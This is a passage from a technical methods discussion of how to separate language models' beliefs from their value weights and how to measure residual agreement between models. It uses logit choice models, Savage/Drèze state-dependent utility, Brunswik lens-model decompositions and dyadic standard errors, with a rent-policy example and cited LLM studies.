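The linear form assumes that every extra home matters equally and that effects do not interact. Estimating the weights also requires beliefs about different effects to vary separately. A standardised weight is the change in utility, in standard deviations, when a belief rises by one standard deviation. With 40 policies and five effects that together explain half of the variation in utility, the standard error of each standardised weight is about 0.12 if the beliefs are uncorrelated. If the model's forecasts of evictions and moving correlate at 0.9, the standard error for those two weights rises to about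 0.28, and it is hard to tell which of the two effects influences the model's utility.

### Fitting weights directly to choices

A researcher can also skip the fitted utilities and estimate the weights from the choices themselves. The usual tool is the logit model, which treats the appeal of each option as a predictable part plus a random part. For a choice between policies i and j, it gives

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(i\text{ over }j)}{\Pr(j\text{ over }i)}=\sum_k w_k\,[\,b_k(i)-b_k(j)\,]$$

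Doubling every weight has the same effect on the choices as halving the randomness, so the data determine only the ratios between weights. A model with large weights may just choose more consistently. The ratios are easy to interpret as trade-offs. In the rent example, both models would give up 125 new homes to prevent one eviction per 1,000 households.

The random part accounts only for random errors, so a mistake that a model makes regularly would look like a preference. For example, a model that plans only one round ahead in a game may look selfish. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* therefore adds terms for short-sighted planning, repeating the previous action and occasional careless choices.

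### Costs inferred from medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit model to the four diagnoses and four model settings it had used to test stated beliefs. The models again stated probabilities and made decisions in separate conversations, and the probability question did not mention costs. For the decision, each model said whether it could decide and what it would decide if it had to. The study counted a model as deferring if it said it could not decide.

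They assumed that each model acts on three costs: one for diagnosing a healthy patient (a false positive), one for missing an ill patient (a false negative) and one for deferring. At stated probability p, the expected losses are

$$L_{\text{diagnose}}=(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad L_{\text{rule out}}=p\,c_{FN},\qquad L_{\text{defer}}=c_D$$

and the logit model makes the probability of each action proportional to e to the power of minus its loss. Yamin and colleagues then searched for the costs that made the model's actual decisions most probable. If a false positive costs 1, a false negative 2 and a deferral 0.4, for example, the cheapest action is to rule the condition out below a probability of 0.2, to diagnose it above 0.6, and to defer in between.

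Yamin and colleagues tested how well the fitted costs described each model by measuring how often its decision had the lowest expected cost given its stated probability. This was true of 82.2 percent of decisions for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 74.6 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 73.1 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 61.3 percent for Llama 4 Scout. A high score does not always mean the costs are informative, because some models deferred on nearly every patient in some tasks. Any sufficiently low cost of deferral would explain those decisions, so they show very little about how the model weighs missed cases against false alarms. Frequent deferral is probably why GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6 percent on diabetes.

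The next experiment tested steering, which here means telling the model what weights to give the consequences. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but many fell short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. This happened most often with DeepSeek.

Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each instruction would reduce the total cost of the model's decisions if the model adopted the stated costs and kept its beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs refitted after the instruction, but this figure overstates the method's accuracy because the refitted costs came from the same decisions whose results were being predicted. Still, the predictions worked while assuming that beliefs stayed fixed,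 which suggests that instructions about costs mainly affect costs.

### A false belief report looks like a difference in values

All these estimates treat the stated probability as the belief behind the decision. Consider a model that must either diagnose a condition or rule it out. If it switches at probability t, the two expected losses are equal there, so

$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}}=\frac{1-t}{t}$$

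A model that starts to diagnose when its stated probability reaches 0.2 appears to treat a missed case as 4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the belief it acts on is really 0.4, it treats a missed case as only 1.5 times as bad. A second model that also acts at a belief of 0.4, and states it accurately, has the same values but would appear to give missed cases far less weight.

The same error in a reported probability distorts the ratio more when the probability is low. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.5 raises the apparent ratio from 1 to 1.5, but reporting 0.1 instead of 0.2 raises it from 4 to 9. If a model reports 0.01 when it acts on 0.02, the apparent ratio rises from 49 to 99. Weights on unlikely disasters are therefore especially hard to estimate.

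Estimated costs can fit a model's decisions perfectly and still be wrong if the model misstates its probabilities. Suppose the model with costs of 1, 2 and 0.4, which defers between 0.2 and 0.6, halves every probability before stating it. Its decisions now appear to change at 0.1 and 0.3. Costs of 1 for a false positive, 7 for a false negative and 0.7 for a deferral reproduce those switching points exactly, so the fit is as good as with the true costs, but the apparent ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs has risen from 2 to 7.

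Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the stated probabilities mattered, but they mostly tested random errors. Adding noise that changed the probabilities by about 10 percent on average moved the median cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent, and averaging five reports moved them by less than 2 percent. Random errors partly cancel across patients, but a model that always halves its probabilities makes the same error every time.

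When the probability question also mentioned the costs, the stated probabilities changed more than they would from repeating the plain question, most clearly for Llama and DeepSeek. This is a reason to leave costs and benefits out of the factual questions.

### Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

Economists have known a more general form of this problem since the mid-twentieth century. Inferring a person's beliefs from her bets works only if money is worth the same to her whether or not the event she is betting on happens. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. An insurance policy costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If she values money equally in both cases, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovery. But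 she may value money more if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a 75 percent chance.

More bets would not settle the matter. Let μ(s) be her probability for state s and u her utility for money in that state. Any other set of probabilities, written with a tilde, predicts exactly the same choices if the utilities change to compensate:

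$$\tilde u_s=\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \tilde\mu(s)\,\tilde u_s=\mu(s)\,u_s$$

As Drèze puts it, probabilities and the scales of state-dependent utilities enter the calculation only as products. The same is true of the medical costs, because a false negative is possible only if the patient is ill and a false positive only if the patient is healthy. At a model's switching point, the odds of illness multiplied by the cost ratio equal 1. Odds of 1 to 4 with a ratio of 4 satisfy this, as do odds of 2 to 3 with a ratio of 1.5.

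Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability avoids the problem by assumption, and he wrote in a letter that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". This was reasonable for predicting choices, because every version of the split between beliefs and values predicts the same ones. It fails when someone needs to know the beliefs or the values separately. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a candidate to win but thinks the victory would be so disastrous that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. Her bets would mislead anyone who wanted her forecast. Grant and Karni (2005), in *Why Does It Matter That Beliefs and Valuations Be Correctly Represented?*, show that an employer who gets the split wrong can design an incentive contract that leads an employee to act against the employer's interests. Comparing values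 between models also requires the correct split.

One way to separate probabilities from values is to observe how choices change as the probabilities change. Drèze describes a sailor who must decide whether to cross the Atlantic when a storm may be coming. He can take on a crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast, which changes the chance of meeting the storm. His choices about bets in these situations can reveal his probabilities and values separately. Drèze uses only observable choices but concedes that the conditions for a full separation will often fail. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices. The impossibility is partly specific to expected utility, since Mononen proves in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that some other theories of choice often allow probabilities and values to be separated.

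Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something the person has no stake in. Suppose the husband has a 50 percent chance of receiving a new drug in a trial. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once that is settled she does not care whether he had the drug. Her bets can therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he had the drug, given that he recovers or given that he does not. If she puts the chance at 60 percent if he recovers and 20 percent if he does not, her overall probability x of recovery must satisfy 0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5, which gives 75 percent. By Bayes' rule, she must then think he has a 60 percent chance of recovering if he does not get the drug.

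### Measuring beliefs or supplying them

The simplest way to get more evidence is to ask each model directly what it believes. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) urged economists to ask people for their subjective probabilities instead of assuming them. If a researcher studying how commuters choose between a car and a train assumes the wrong travel times, the estimated preferences will generally be wrong, and, as Manski points out elsewhere, data on more commuters will not correct them. Once the beliefs are measured, only the weights remain unknown. This method assumes that the belief a model states is the one behind its choice, which needs to be checked with the tests described earlier.

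Another solution avoids that assumption by supplying the probabilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also consider the choices a person would make under hypothetical probabilities. Those choices reveal her values, and her actual choices then reveal her beliefs, provided that her values are the same in both settings. Hypothetical questions are easy to ask a language model, and Yamin and colleagues used a method close to this one. They added a sentence to the decision prompt giving an estimated probability that the patient had the condition. The estimate was either the model's own earlier answer or the true probability, calculated from patient data or from networks specified by clinicians.

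| Model setting | Decisions matching fitted costs, no probability given | Own probability given | True probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The models' decisions became much more consistent, but the fitted weights on deferring and making mistakes also changed. The models deferred less, as if deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the true probabilities would improve the decisions, assuming the probabilities changed only the models' beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation was 0.75 when they also used the weights fitted after the prompt, but those weights were fitted to the same decisions being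 predicted. They conclude that giving a model a probability also changes its effective preferences.

Showing a model its own stated probability changed its decisions, although the number should have told it nothing new if it was already acting on it. The model may have been acting on a different belief, in which case the original estimates of how it weighs consequences were wrong and its values need not have changed. Or the added sentence may have suggested that someone had already assessed the patient and now expected a decision. A control prompt could say that someone has estimated the probability without giving the number. If that alone reduced deferral, the suggestion of a prior assessment would explain at least part of the change.

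A researcher can estimate a model's weights for the housing policies in two ways. The first uses the model's own forecasts. The second supplies forecasts in the prompt, such as 10 fewer evictions per 1,000 households and 1,000 fewer homes, and varies them independently, which also removes the problem of forecasts that move together. If the first method implies that preventing an eviction is worth 125 homes and the second implies 40, the researcher should not report either figure as the model's value until the cause of the difference is clear. The supplied forecasts need to be believable, because the model may otherwise ignore them and rely on its own.

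### Asking a model for its weights

Asking each model how much it cares about evictions and new homes would be much easier than fitting weights to its decisions, but when Yamin and colleagues tried asking about medical diagnoses, the fitted weights matched decisions better for every model. They asked how much weight each error and deferral should get relative to the others, first for the diagnosis in general and then for a particular patient. The general answers matched between 24.2 and 58.0 percent of a model's decisions, depending on the model, and the answers for particular patients did little better. The models' answers often exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

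The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs over the self-reports, because the fitted costs were chosen to match the decisions. Also, a model asked what the costs "should be" may describe an ideal that its decisions don't follow. A doctor could sincerely say that missing heart disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm and still not practise that way.

Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* provides a cleaner test. They had four small models, each with and without reasoning, choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for policies were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. Neither option was better on all four. Each model named its choice and the attribute that mattered most. Because the prompt stated the attributes, the researchers did not need to measure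 the models' beliefs about them.

Each AI model's weights were estimated by fitting a logit model to its choices on 400 problems, then tested on 100 new ones. The fitted weights predicted 80.4 percent of the new choices, compared with 69.2 percent for a rule that weighted every attribute equally. The attribute the AI model named matched the one with the largest fitted contribution only 61.0 percent of the time. Asking the AI model in a new conversation to score each attribute's importance from 0 to 1 gave almost the same result, 61.3 percent.

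The 61 percent figure understates the models' self-knowledge. Freedman and Toni compared the attribute each model named with the one that most favoured the option their fitted weights predicted. In about a fifth of cases the model had chosen the other option, so it would naturally name an attribute that favoured that one. Many of the other mismatches were close calls. When Freedman and Toni instead used the attribute that most favoured the option actually chosen, the model named a different one in 42.0 percent of the closest quarter of cases but only 11.0 percent of the clearest quarter. The results also varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the attribute identified by the weights in 85.2 percent of the policy choices, while GPT-5-nano without reasoning did so in 36.8 percent of the software choices.

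In 314 cases where the named and fitted attributes differed, removing the fitted attribute from the prompt changed the model's choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the named attribute. Researchers should therefore estimate a model's weights from its choices instead of asking the model for them.

Estimated weights still need a test on new choices. For the housing policies, the researcher can leave out one policy at a time, fit the weights to the other 39 and predict the utility of the missing one. If these predictions are no better than those from weights of equal size, with signs fixed in advance, the differences between the fitted weights are probably noise.

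## Measuring the agreement that remains

### Splitting the covariance

Written out for two models, A and B, the regressions that estimate the weights leave a remainder r for each:

$$u_A=a_A+\sum_k w_{Ak}\,b_{Ak}+r_A,\qquad u_B=a_B+\sum_k w_{Bk}\,b_{Bk}+r_B$$

Residual agreement is the correlation between the two remainders across the policies. To see how it relates to raw agreement, substitute these expressions into the covariance of the utilities and multiply out:

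$$\operatorname{Cov}(u_A,u_B)=S+X+\operatorname{Cov}(r_A,r_B)$$

$$S=\sum_{k,l} w_{Ak}\,w_{Bl}\operatorname{Cov}(b_{Ak},b_{Bl}),\qquad X=\sum_k w_{Ak}\operatorname{Cov}(b_{Ak},r_B)+\sum_l w_{Bl}\operatorname{Cov}(b_{Bl},r_A)$$

S is the part that comes from beliefs and weights together. X contains the cross terms, which pair one model's beliefs with the other's remainder. Raw agreement is the total divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

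S can be large even when the models care about different things, because it includes products of different consequences. For example, A might care only about evictions and B only about new homes. If the policies that A expects to prevent evictions are the ones that B expects to produce homes, S is large.

The cross terms, which relate one model's remainder to the other model's beliefs, need checking. Regression guarantees that A's remainder is uncorrelated with A's own measured beliefs, but it may still correlate with B's. If B's forecasts of evictions predict A's remainder, A's utilities respond to something that B's answers capture and A's do not. The researcher may have measured A's forecasts badly, or left out an effect that correlates with B's forecasts. Putting both models' beliefs into both regressions would make the cross terms zero, but it would also hide these problems and treat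 B's forecasts as if A had made them.

An example with a single consequence shows how the parts add up. Both utilities and both beliefs have a variance of 1, both weights are 0.8, and the beliefs have a correlation of 0.8. The remainders have a variance of 0.36, a correlation of 0.25 with each other, and no correlation with either model's beliefs. The right-hand column changes only the sign of B's weight.

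| Part of the covariance | Same weights | B's weight reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and weights | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | −0.512 |
| Cross terms | 0 | 0 |
| Remainders | 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Raw agreement | 0.60 | −0.42 |
| Residual agreement | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Psychologists have used almost the same calculation since 1964 to study human judges. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe the framework behind it, in which a person infers something unseen from several visible cues, as a forecaster infers tomorrow's weather from today's temperature and rainfall. The full equation for the agreement between two judges is

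$$r=G\,R_A R_B+C\sqrt{1-R_A^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_B^2}$$

R measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts a judge's answers. G is the correlation between the two judges' predicted answers. C is the correlation between the parts of their answers that the cues don't predict, so it is an older name for residual agreement. In the example with equal weights, G and both Rs are 0.8 and C is 0.25. The equation has no cross terms because both judges see the same cues. Two language models with different forecasts are in effect working from different cues, a case that Stewart (1976) covered in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*.

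In *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) drop the term containing C because it is usually small. The remaining term shows how inconsistency can look like disagreement. They describe a study of 16 insurance managers who judged job candidates, in which R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If the managers with the lowest and highest R applied identical weights and their remainders were unrelated, their judgments would correlate at only 0.45 × 0.70, or about 0.32. Similarly, weak raw agreement between two AI models is poor evidence that they weigh consequences differently.

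### What residual agreement leaves out

Suppose the consequence in the example is the number of new homes. With B's weight reversed, A wants more homes and B wants fewer, but residual agreement is still 0.25, because the regression removed the part of each model's preferences that the forecasts predict, including the model's attitude to what it forecasts. The weights reflect values, so residual agreement misses an important kind of agreement in values. If two models cared only about homes, and to the same degree, their remainders would be only noise and their residual agreement would be about zero.

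Raw agreement fell when the weight changed sign, but it would also have fallen to −0.42 if the models had kept equal weights and their forecasts had correlated at −0.8 instead of 0.8. Residual agreement would be 0.25 in both cases. Models with opposite values and models with opposite forecasts can therefore produce the same two numbers. To tell them apart, the researcher has to report separately how similar the models' beliefs, weights and remainders are.

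*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, is the closest precedent for reporting beliefs and weights separately. The researchers asked 21 models which of two responses was better, for 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or correctness. These attribute judgments serve as the model's beliefs, and a logistic regression of its overall choices on them gives its weights.

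Cao and colleagues set aside two small models that mostly picked whichever response came second. When two of the other 19 models preferred different responses, they still agreed 85.9 percent of the time on which response had more of an attribute. Cao and colleagues call this a hidden consensus. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how much weight the models give each attribute.

The consensus is weaker than that figure suggests. The figure includes an attribute only if both models gave the same definite answer in both orders of presentation, which happened in 22 percent of the comparisons. When Cao and colleagues counted "no clear answer" as an answer, agreement beyond chance was lower for attributes (0.425) than for overall choices (0.491). Agreement was also low on some heavily weighted attributes. Models that chose different winners agreed 66.0 percent of the time on which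 response had the more correct final answer and 64.2 percent of the time on factual accuracy. For the housing policies, the researcher should therefore report the correlation of beliefs for each consequence, because an average could hide disagreement about the effect that decides most of the preferences.

The weights differed between models, with an average correlation of 0.609. Weights fitted to two halves of the same model's data had a corrected correlation of at least 0.911, so sampling noise explains little of the difference. Forty policies will give much noisier weights than 50,013 pairs of responses, which makes the same split-half comparison essential.

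With only a few consequences, a correlation is a poor measure of how similar two sets of weights are. Two models with weights of (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) on two consequences both prefer more of each, yet their weights correlate at −1. This is because the correlation between two pairs of weights depends only on which weight in each pair is above that model's average and which is below. If the researcher recodes the first consequence from "homes built" to "homes not built", both models' first weights change sign and the correlation becomes +1.

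### Giving both models the same forecasts

A measure without this defect asks how far the models would agree if they expected the same things. The researcher takes one set of forecasts, b*, and applies each model's own weights to it:

$$\hat u_A=\sum_k w_{Ak}\,b^*_k,\qquad \hat u_B=\sum_k w_{Bk}\,b^*_k$$

The correlation between these predictions across the policies is the agreement under common beliefs. For the weights (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), if the two forecasts are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the covariance between the predictions is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each prediction has a variance of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, so the agreement is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. Recoding a consequence doesn't change this agreement.

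The result does depend on the list of policies. If the policies that bring more of one consequence tend to bring less of the other, the same weights lead to much less agreement:

| Correlation between the two consequences | Agreement under common beliefs |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.00 |

The researcher should therefore report agreement under common beliefs for the whole list, and again for the policies that involve a trade-off.

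An obvious choice for b* is the average forecast of all the models. Repeating the calculation with A's forecasts and then with B's shows whether the result depends on that choice. The weights have to be in natural units, such as utility per home. A standardised weight depends on how widely a model's own forecasts vary, so using it would reintroduce differences in belief.

The researcher should not re-estimate the weights using the common forecasts, because refitting assumes that each model acts on judgments that may not be its own. Cao and colleagues did something like this when they gave every model the same attribute judgments and refitted the weights. The refitted weights had an average correlation of 0.575 and predicted the models' choices about as well as the originals, with roughly 82 percent accuracy either way. But if A expects every policy to produce half as many homes as the common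 forecast, a refit will halve A's weight on homes, and a difference in forecasts will look like a difference in values.

Agreement under common beliefs can also exaggerate similarity, because it covers only the part of the utilities that the questionnaire explains. With a single consequence, it can only be +1 or −1, even if both models barely care about that consequence. Adding each model's remainder back to its prediction gives a more realistic figure if the remainders stay the same under the common forecasts. In the one-consequence example, this figure is 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73 with equal weights and −0.64 + 0.09 = −0.55 with opposite ones. With equal weights, the models would agree more under common forecasts than they do now (0.60), because their current forecasts are similar but not identical.

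Like the regressions, these calculations assume that effects add together. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if people combine cues in some other way, the importance of a single cue may be impossible to assess. If evictions affect a model's preferences only when rents are rising, for example, the model has no single weight on evictions to compare.

### Why no percentage is "due to beliefs"

A statement such as "beliefs explain 60 percent of the agreement" is misleading because beliefs and weights are multiplied together, and their product can't be divided into a share for each, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share for width and a share for length. In the one-consequence example, beliefs and weights together contribute 0.512 of the 0.602 covariance. That 0.512 would disappear if the models' beliefs were unrelated, so beliefs appear to account for 85 percent of the agreement.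 It would also disappear if one model put no weight on the consequence, so weights appear to account for 85 percent too. With the 15 percent from the remainders, the total is 185 percent.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players produces together, gives an answer by convention. It adds the players one at a time, records how much each one contributes, and averages over every possible order. Here the players are shared beliefs and shared weights. Neither produces any covariance alone, and together they produce 0.512, so whichever is added last contributes all of it. Averaging over the two orders gives each 0.256, or about 43 percent of the total.

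That answer assumes that when weights are not shared, one of them is zero. If they are opposite instead, shared beliefs without shared weights produce −0.512. Beliefs then contribute −0.512 when they are added first and +0.512 when they are added last, which averages to zero, so the whole 0.512 is attributed to the weights. The share due to beliefs falls from 43 percent to zero, even though the two models are the same as before.

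Sequential regression requires a different choice, which is the order in which to enter the predictors. A researcher might predict A's utilities from A's forecasts and then see how much B's utilities add. In the example, the forecasts explain 64 percent of the variance and B's utilities add 1.4 percentage points. In the opposite order, B's utilities explain 36 percent and the forecasts add 29 points. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this a first-come-first-served system and recommends averaging over all the orders. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces that method to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman and colleagues. The averages here are 47 percent for the forecasts and 19 percent for B's utilities. They don't depend on the order, but they still don't show which predictor is responsible for the variance that either could explain.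 A researcher who reports only the 1.4 points could easily lead readers to conclude that the models share almost no values, even though they have the same weight in this example.

The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which demographers and economists use to explain gaps between groups, such as the pay gap between men and women, deals with differences instead of correlations. It suits a single policy on which two models disagree. Because fitted utilities have no natural zero, the list must include "no new policy" as an item, and the researcher measures the other utilities from there. With one consequence, the gap is

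$$u_A-u_B=w_A(b_A-b_B)+(w_A-w_B)\,b_B+(r_A-r_B)$$

The difference in beliefs is multiplied here by A's weight. We could just as well multiply it by B's weight, and multiply the difference in weights by A's belief. If A expects a rent limit to prevent 1,000 homes and assigns 0.0004 to each, while B expects it to prevent 2,000 and assigns 0.0002 to each, both utilities fall by 0.4 and there is no gap. The difference in beliefs contributes +0.4 and the difference in weights −0.4 when we use A's weight, but +0.2 and −0.2 when we use B's. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) has a three-part version that keeps the overlap as a separate term. In this example, it gives +0.2 for beliefs, −0.4 for weights and +0.2 for their interaction.

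If the models' weights have opposite signs, even the direction of the belief contribution depends on the choice. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, using data on deaths among men and women in intensive care. They compared the two versions of the decomposition in 139 patient subsets. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only 2. The problem was worse with a more flexible model, TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data, which produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

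Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both versions rather than averaging them, because averaging a positive and a negative number hides the conflict. They also point out that there are many ways to define a pooled reference group. Their advice applies to language models too. The covariance split is enough to measure agreement across the whole list if the researcher leaves S undivided and reports the similarity of beliefs and weights beside it.

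### One set of weights for all the models

A researcher could fit one set of weights to all the models instead of a separate set to each. Pooling gives steadier estimates, which helps with only 40 policies, but it changes what the remainder means. If a model gives evictions more weight than average, its remainder will now include part of the effect of evictions on its preferences.

Suppose model A's weights on two consequences are (0.8, 0.4), model B's are (0.4, 0.8), and their forecasts are identical. With separate weights, the models' remainders each have a variance of 0.20 and correlate at 0.25, which is the residual agreement. Pooling gives both models weights of (0.6, 0.6), which adds 0.2 times the first consequence minus 0.2 times the second to A's remainder, and the opposite to B's. The covariance of the remainders falls from 0.05 to −0.03, their variance rises to 0.28, and residual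 agreement becomes −0.11.

Pooled residual agreement is more informative about values in one respect, because it reflects differences in weights, but it can't show whether a low result comes from those differences or from concerns outside the questionnaire. The main analysis should use model-specific weights, with a pooled fit as a check. If the two give similar residual agreement, the differences between the fitted weights matter little for that result.

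### A precedent from sentence selection

One study has measured how much agreement between many models remains after an obvious control, though the control was not for beliefs. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) gave 18 models 120 web documents and asked them to rank every sentence by importance. The researchers compared the top fifth of each ranking with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes on a website.

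Two models can pick the same sentences just because both favour long sentences near the beginning. To allow for this, Nakayashiki and Watanabe replaced each chosen sentence at random with one of similar position and length, calculated how much two such random selections would overlap, and subtracted that from the actual overlap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shared 62.3 percent of their choices. Position and length accounted for 42.0 percentage points of that, leaving an excess of 20.3 points. The median excess over all 153 pairs of models was 9.3 points, compared with 4.0 for two readers.

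Getting the expected overlap right took three attempts. In one faulty version, two chosen sentences could be given the same replacement, so the random selections were smaller than the real ones and their overlap was too low. This made two pairs of simple algorithms from before the era of language models seem to agree more than two readers did. In the corrected version, the excess was within 0.006 of zero for every pair that included a random selector, and within 0.011 for all ten pairs of simple algorithms.

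The housing comparison needs a similar check on cases where the answer is known. The researcher can create artificial utilities from each model's measured forecasts and fitted weights, add random remainders that are independent between models, and run the whole calculation on them many times. The residual agreement should average zero, and if it doesn't, the procedure has a mistake.

The size of the excess depends on how closely replacement sentences must match the originals. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe required replacements to be twice as close in position and length, the excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.083. When they allowed replacements to be twice as far away, it rose to 0.317. Under the tight rule, more than a quarter of the sentences could only be replaced by themselves, so they could not add to the excess. The models stayed ahead of the readers under all three rules.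 The ranking of pairs is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers, and the same is probably true of residual agreement when the researcher adds or removes consequences.

The comparison with readers is less reliable than the comparison among models. Only the models were following an instruction. Each model also contributed its highest-ranked sentences, while a reader who had highlighted too many contributed a random selection of them. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe also selected the models' sentences at random, the excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122.

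They go too far when they argue that, because the task has no correct answer, the excess bears on whether models want the same things. Two models may choose the same sentence because they share a belief about what the document is about. The subtraction also discards any agreement that comes from a shared preference for early sentences, just as residual agreement discards shared weights. Position and length are also much easier to control for than each model's own forecasts, because they are the same for every model and easy to measure exactly.

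### The ceiling set by noise

Two models can't agree with each other more than their own consistency allows. If the remainders have reliabilities R_A and R_B, and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, then

$$\text{residual agreement}\le\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

The remainder is less reliable than the utility it came from, because the regression removes part of the signal and leaves all the noise. In the one-consequence example, a utility with a reliability of 0.90 has a noise variance of 0.10. The remainder has a total variance of 0.36, including all of that noise, so its reliability is 0.26/0.36, or 0.72. If both models are equally noisy, residual agreement can't exceed 0.72, and the observed 0.25 is about 35 percent of that maximum.

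The researcher estimates the reliability of the remainders by fitting utilities separately to the two wordings of the preference questions, computing remainders from each fit, and correlating the two sets. The formula already used for stated beliefs converts that correlation into the reliability of the combined measure. The results should include both the observed and the corrected residual agreement, because the correction becomes unstable when reliability is low.

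The ceiling for a model's agreement with other models should be its agreement with itself, which varies from model to model. In the sentence study, GPT-5.4's excess agreement with a second run of itself was 0.272, while GPT-4o's was only 0.101. GPT-5.4's excess agreement with Claude Opus 5 was 0.203, about 75 percent of its own consistency. Nakayashiki and Watanabe had decided in advance that something must be wrong if any two models agreed more than GPT-5.4 agreed with itself, and two of Google's Gemini models did, at 0.289. They conclude that two models from one company can be as alike as two runs of one model. But the ceiling for that pair should come from the Gemini models' own consistency, which may be higher than GPT-5.4's.

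### Many pairs, few models

Eighteen models make 153 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each model appears in 17 pairs, so a model with unusual preferences lowers agreement in all 17. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) explains that standard errors are typically too small if the analysis ignores this dependence.

The error can be large. Suppose the agreement of a pair is an overall average plus a contribution from each of the two models, with variance σ², plus something specific to the pair, with variance τ². For n models, the variance of the mean over all pairs is

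$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{2\tau^2}{n(n-1)}$$

Treating the pairs as independent gives a variance for the mean agreement of (2σ² + τ²) divided by the number of pairs. With 18 models, and half of the variance between pairs coming from the individual models, the true standard error is three times the one that assumes independence.

*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) provides a standard correction, which allows the errors of any two pairs that share a member to be correlated. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) applied such a correction to six years of published studies of pairs of countries. The original standard errors were about half the correct size, but two-thirds of the significant results remained significant. The correction needs many units, and a comparison of language models may have only ten. With so few, leaving out one model at a time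 and reporting how far the average moves is more informative.

Models from the same developer are a further problem because they probably share training data and methods as well as factual errors. Eight of the 21 models that Cao and colleagues studied belong to the Qwen family, so 28 of the 210 possible pairs are within that family. A researcher can use one model from each developer, or average the pairs within each combination of developers before averaging overall. When leaving models out, it makes sense to drop a whole developer at a time. Researchers should also report results for pairs within a family separately from those for pairs across families. In the sentence study, excluding same-company pairs made little difference. The median was 0.089 for the 143 pairs from different companies, compared with 0.093 for all 153 pairs.

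Because the policies are also a sample, a residual agreement of 0.25 across 40 independent policies has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.52, even before allowing for uncertainty in the weights. With 200 policies, the interval is about 0.12 to 0.38. A bootstrap gives a better estimate of the interval by drawing policies at random with replacement, refitting every model's weights on each draw and recomputing the agreement. If the list contains five versions of a rent limit, the bootstrap should draw or omit them as a group, because they aren't five independent tests.

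Resampling policies is enough for a claim about the particular models in a study, but a claim about capable models in general also has to account for which models the researcher happened to include. Nakayashiki and Watanabe resampled only the websites their documents came from. Each of their intervals describes one pair well, but the same 18 models make up all 99 pairs whose intervals lay entirely above the readers' interval, so those pairs are not 99 separate confirmations.

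### When the models expect the same things

The reason for running the test is that models have similar beliefs, but when those beliefs are nearly identical, it is hard to establish that model A's preferences follow its own forecasts rather than another model's. Each model's weights can still be estimated, because they come from differences between policies, and a model's forecasts can vary widely across policies even if every other model makes the same forecasts.

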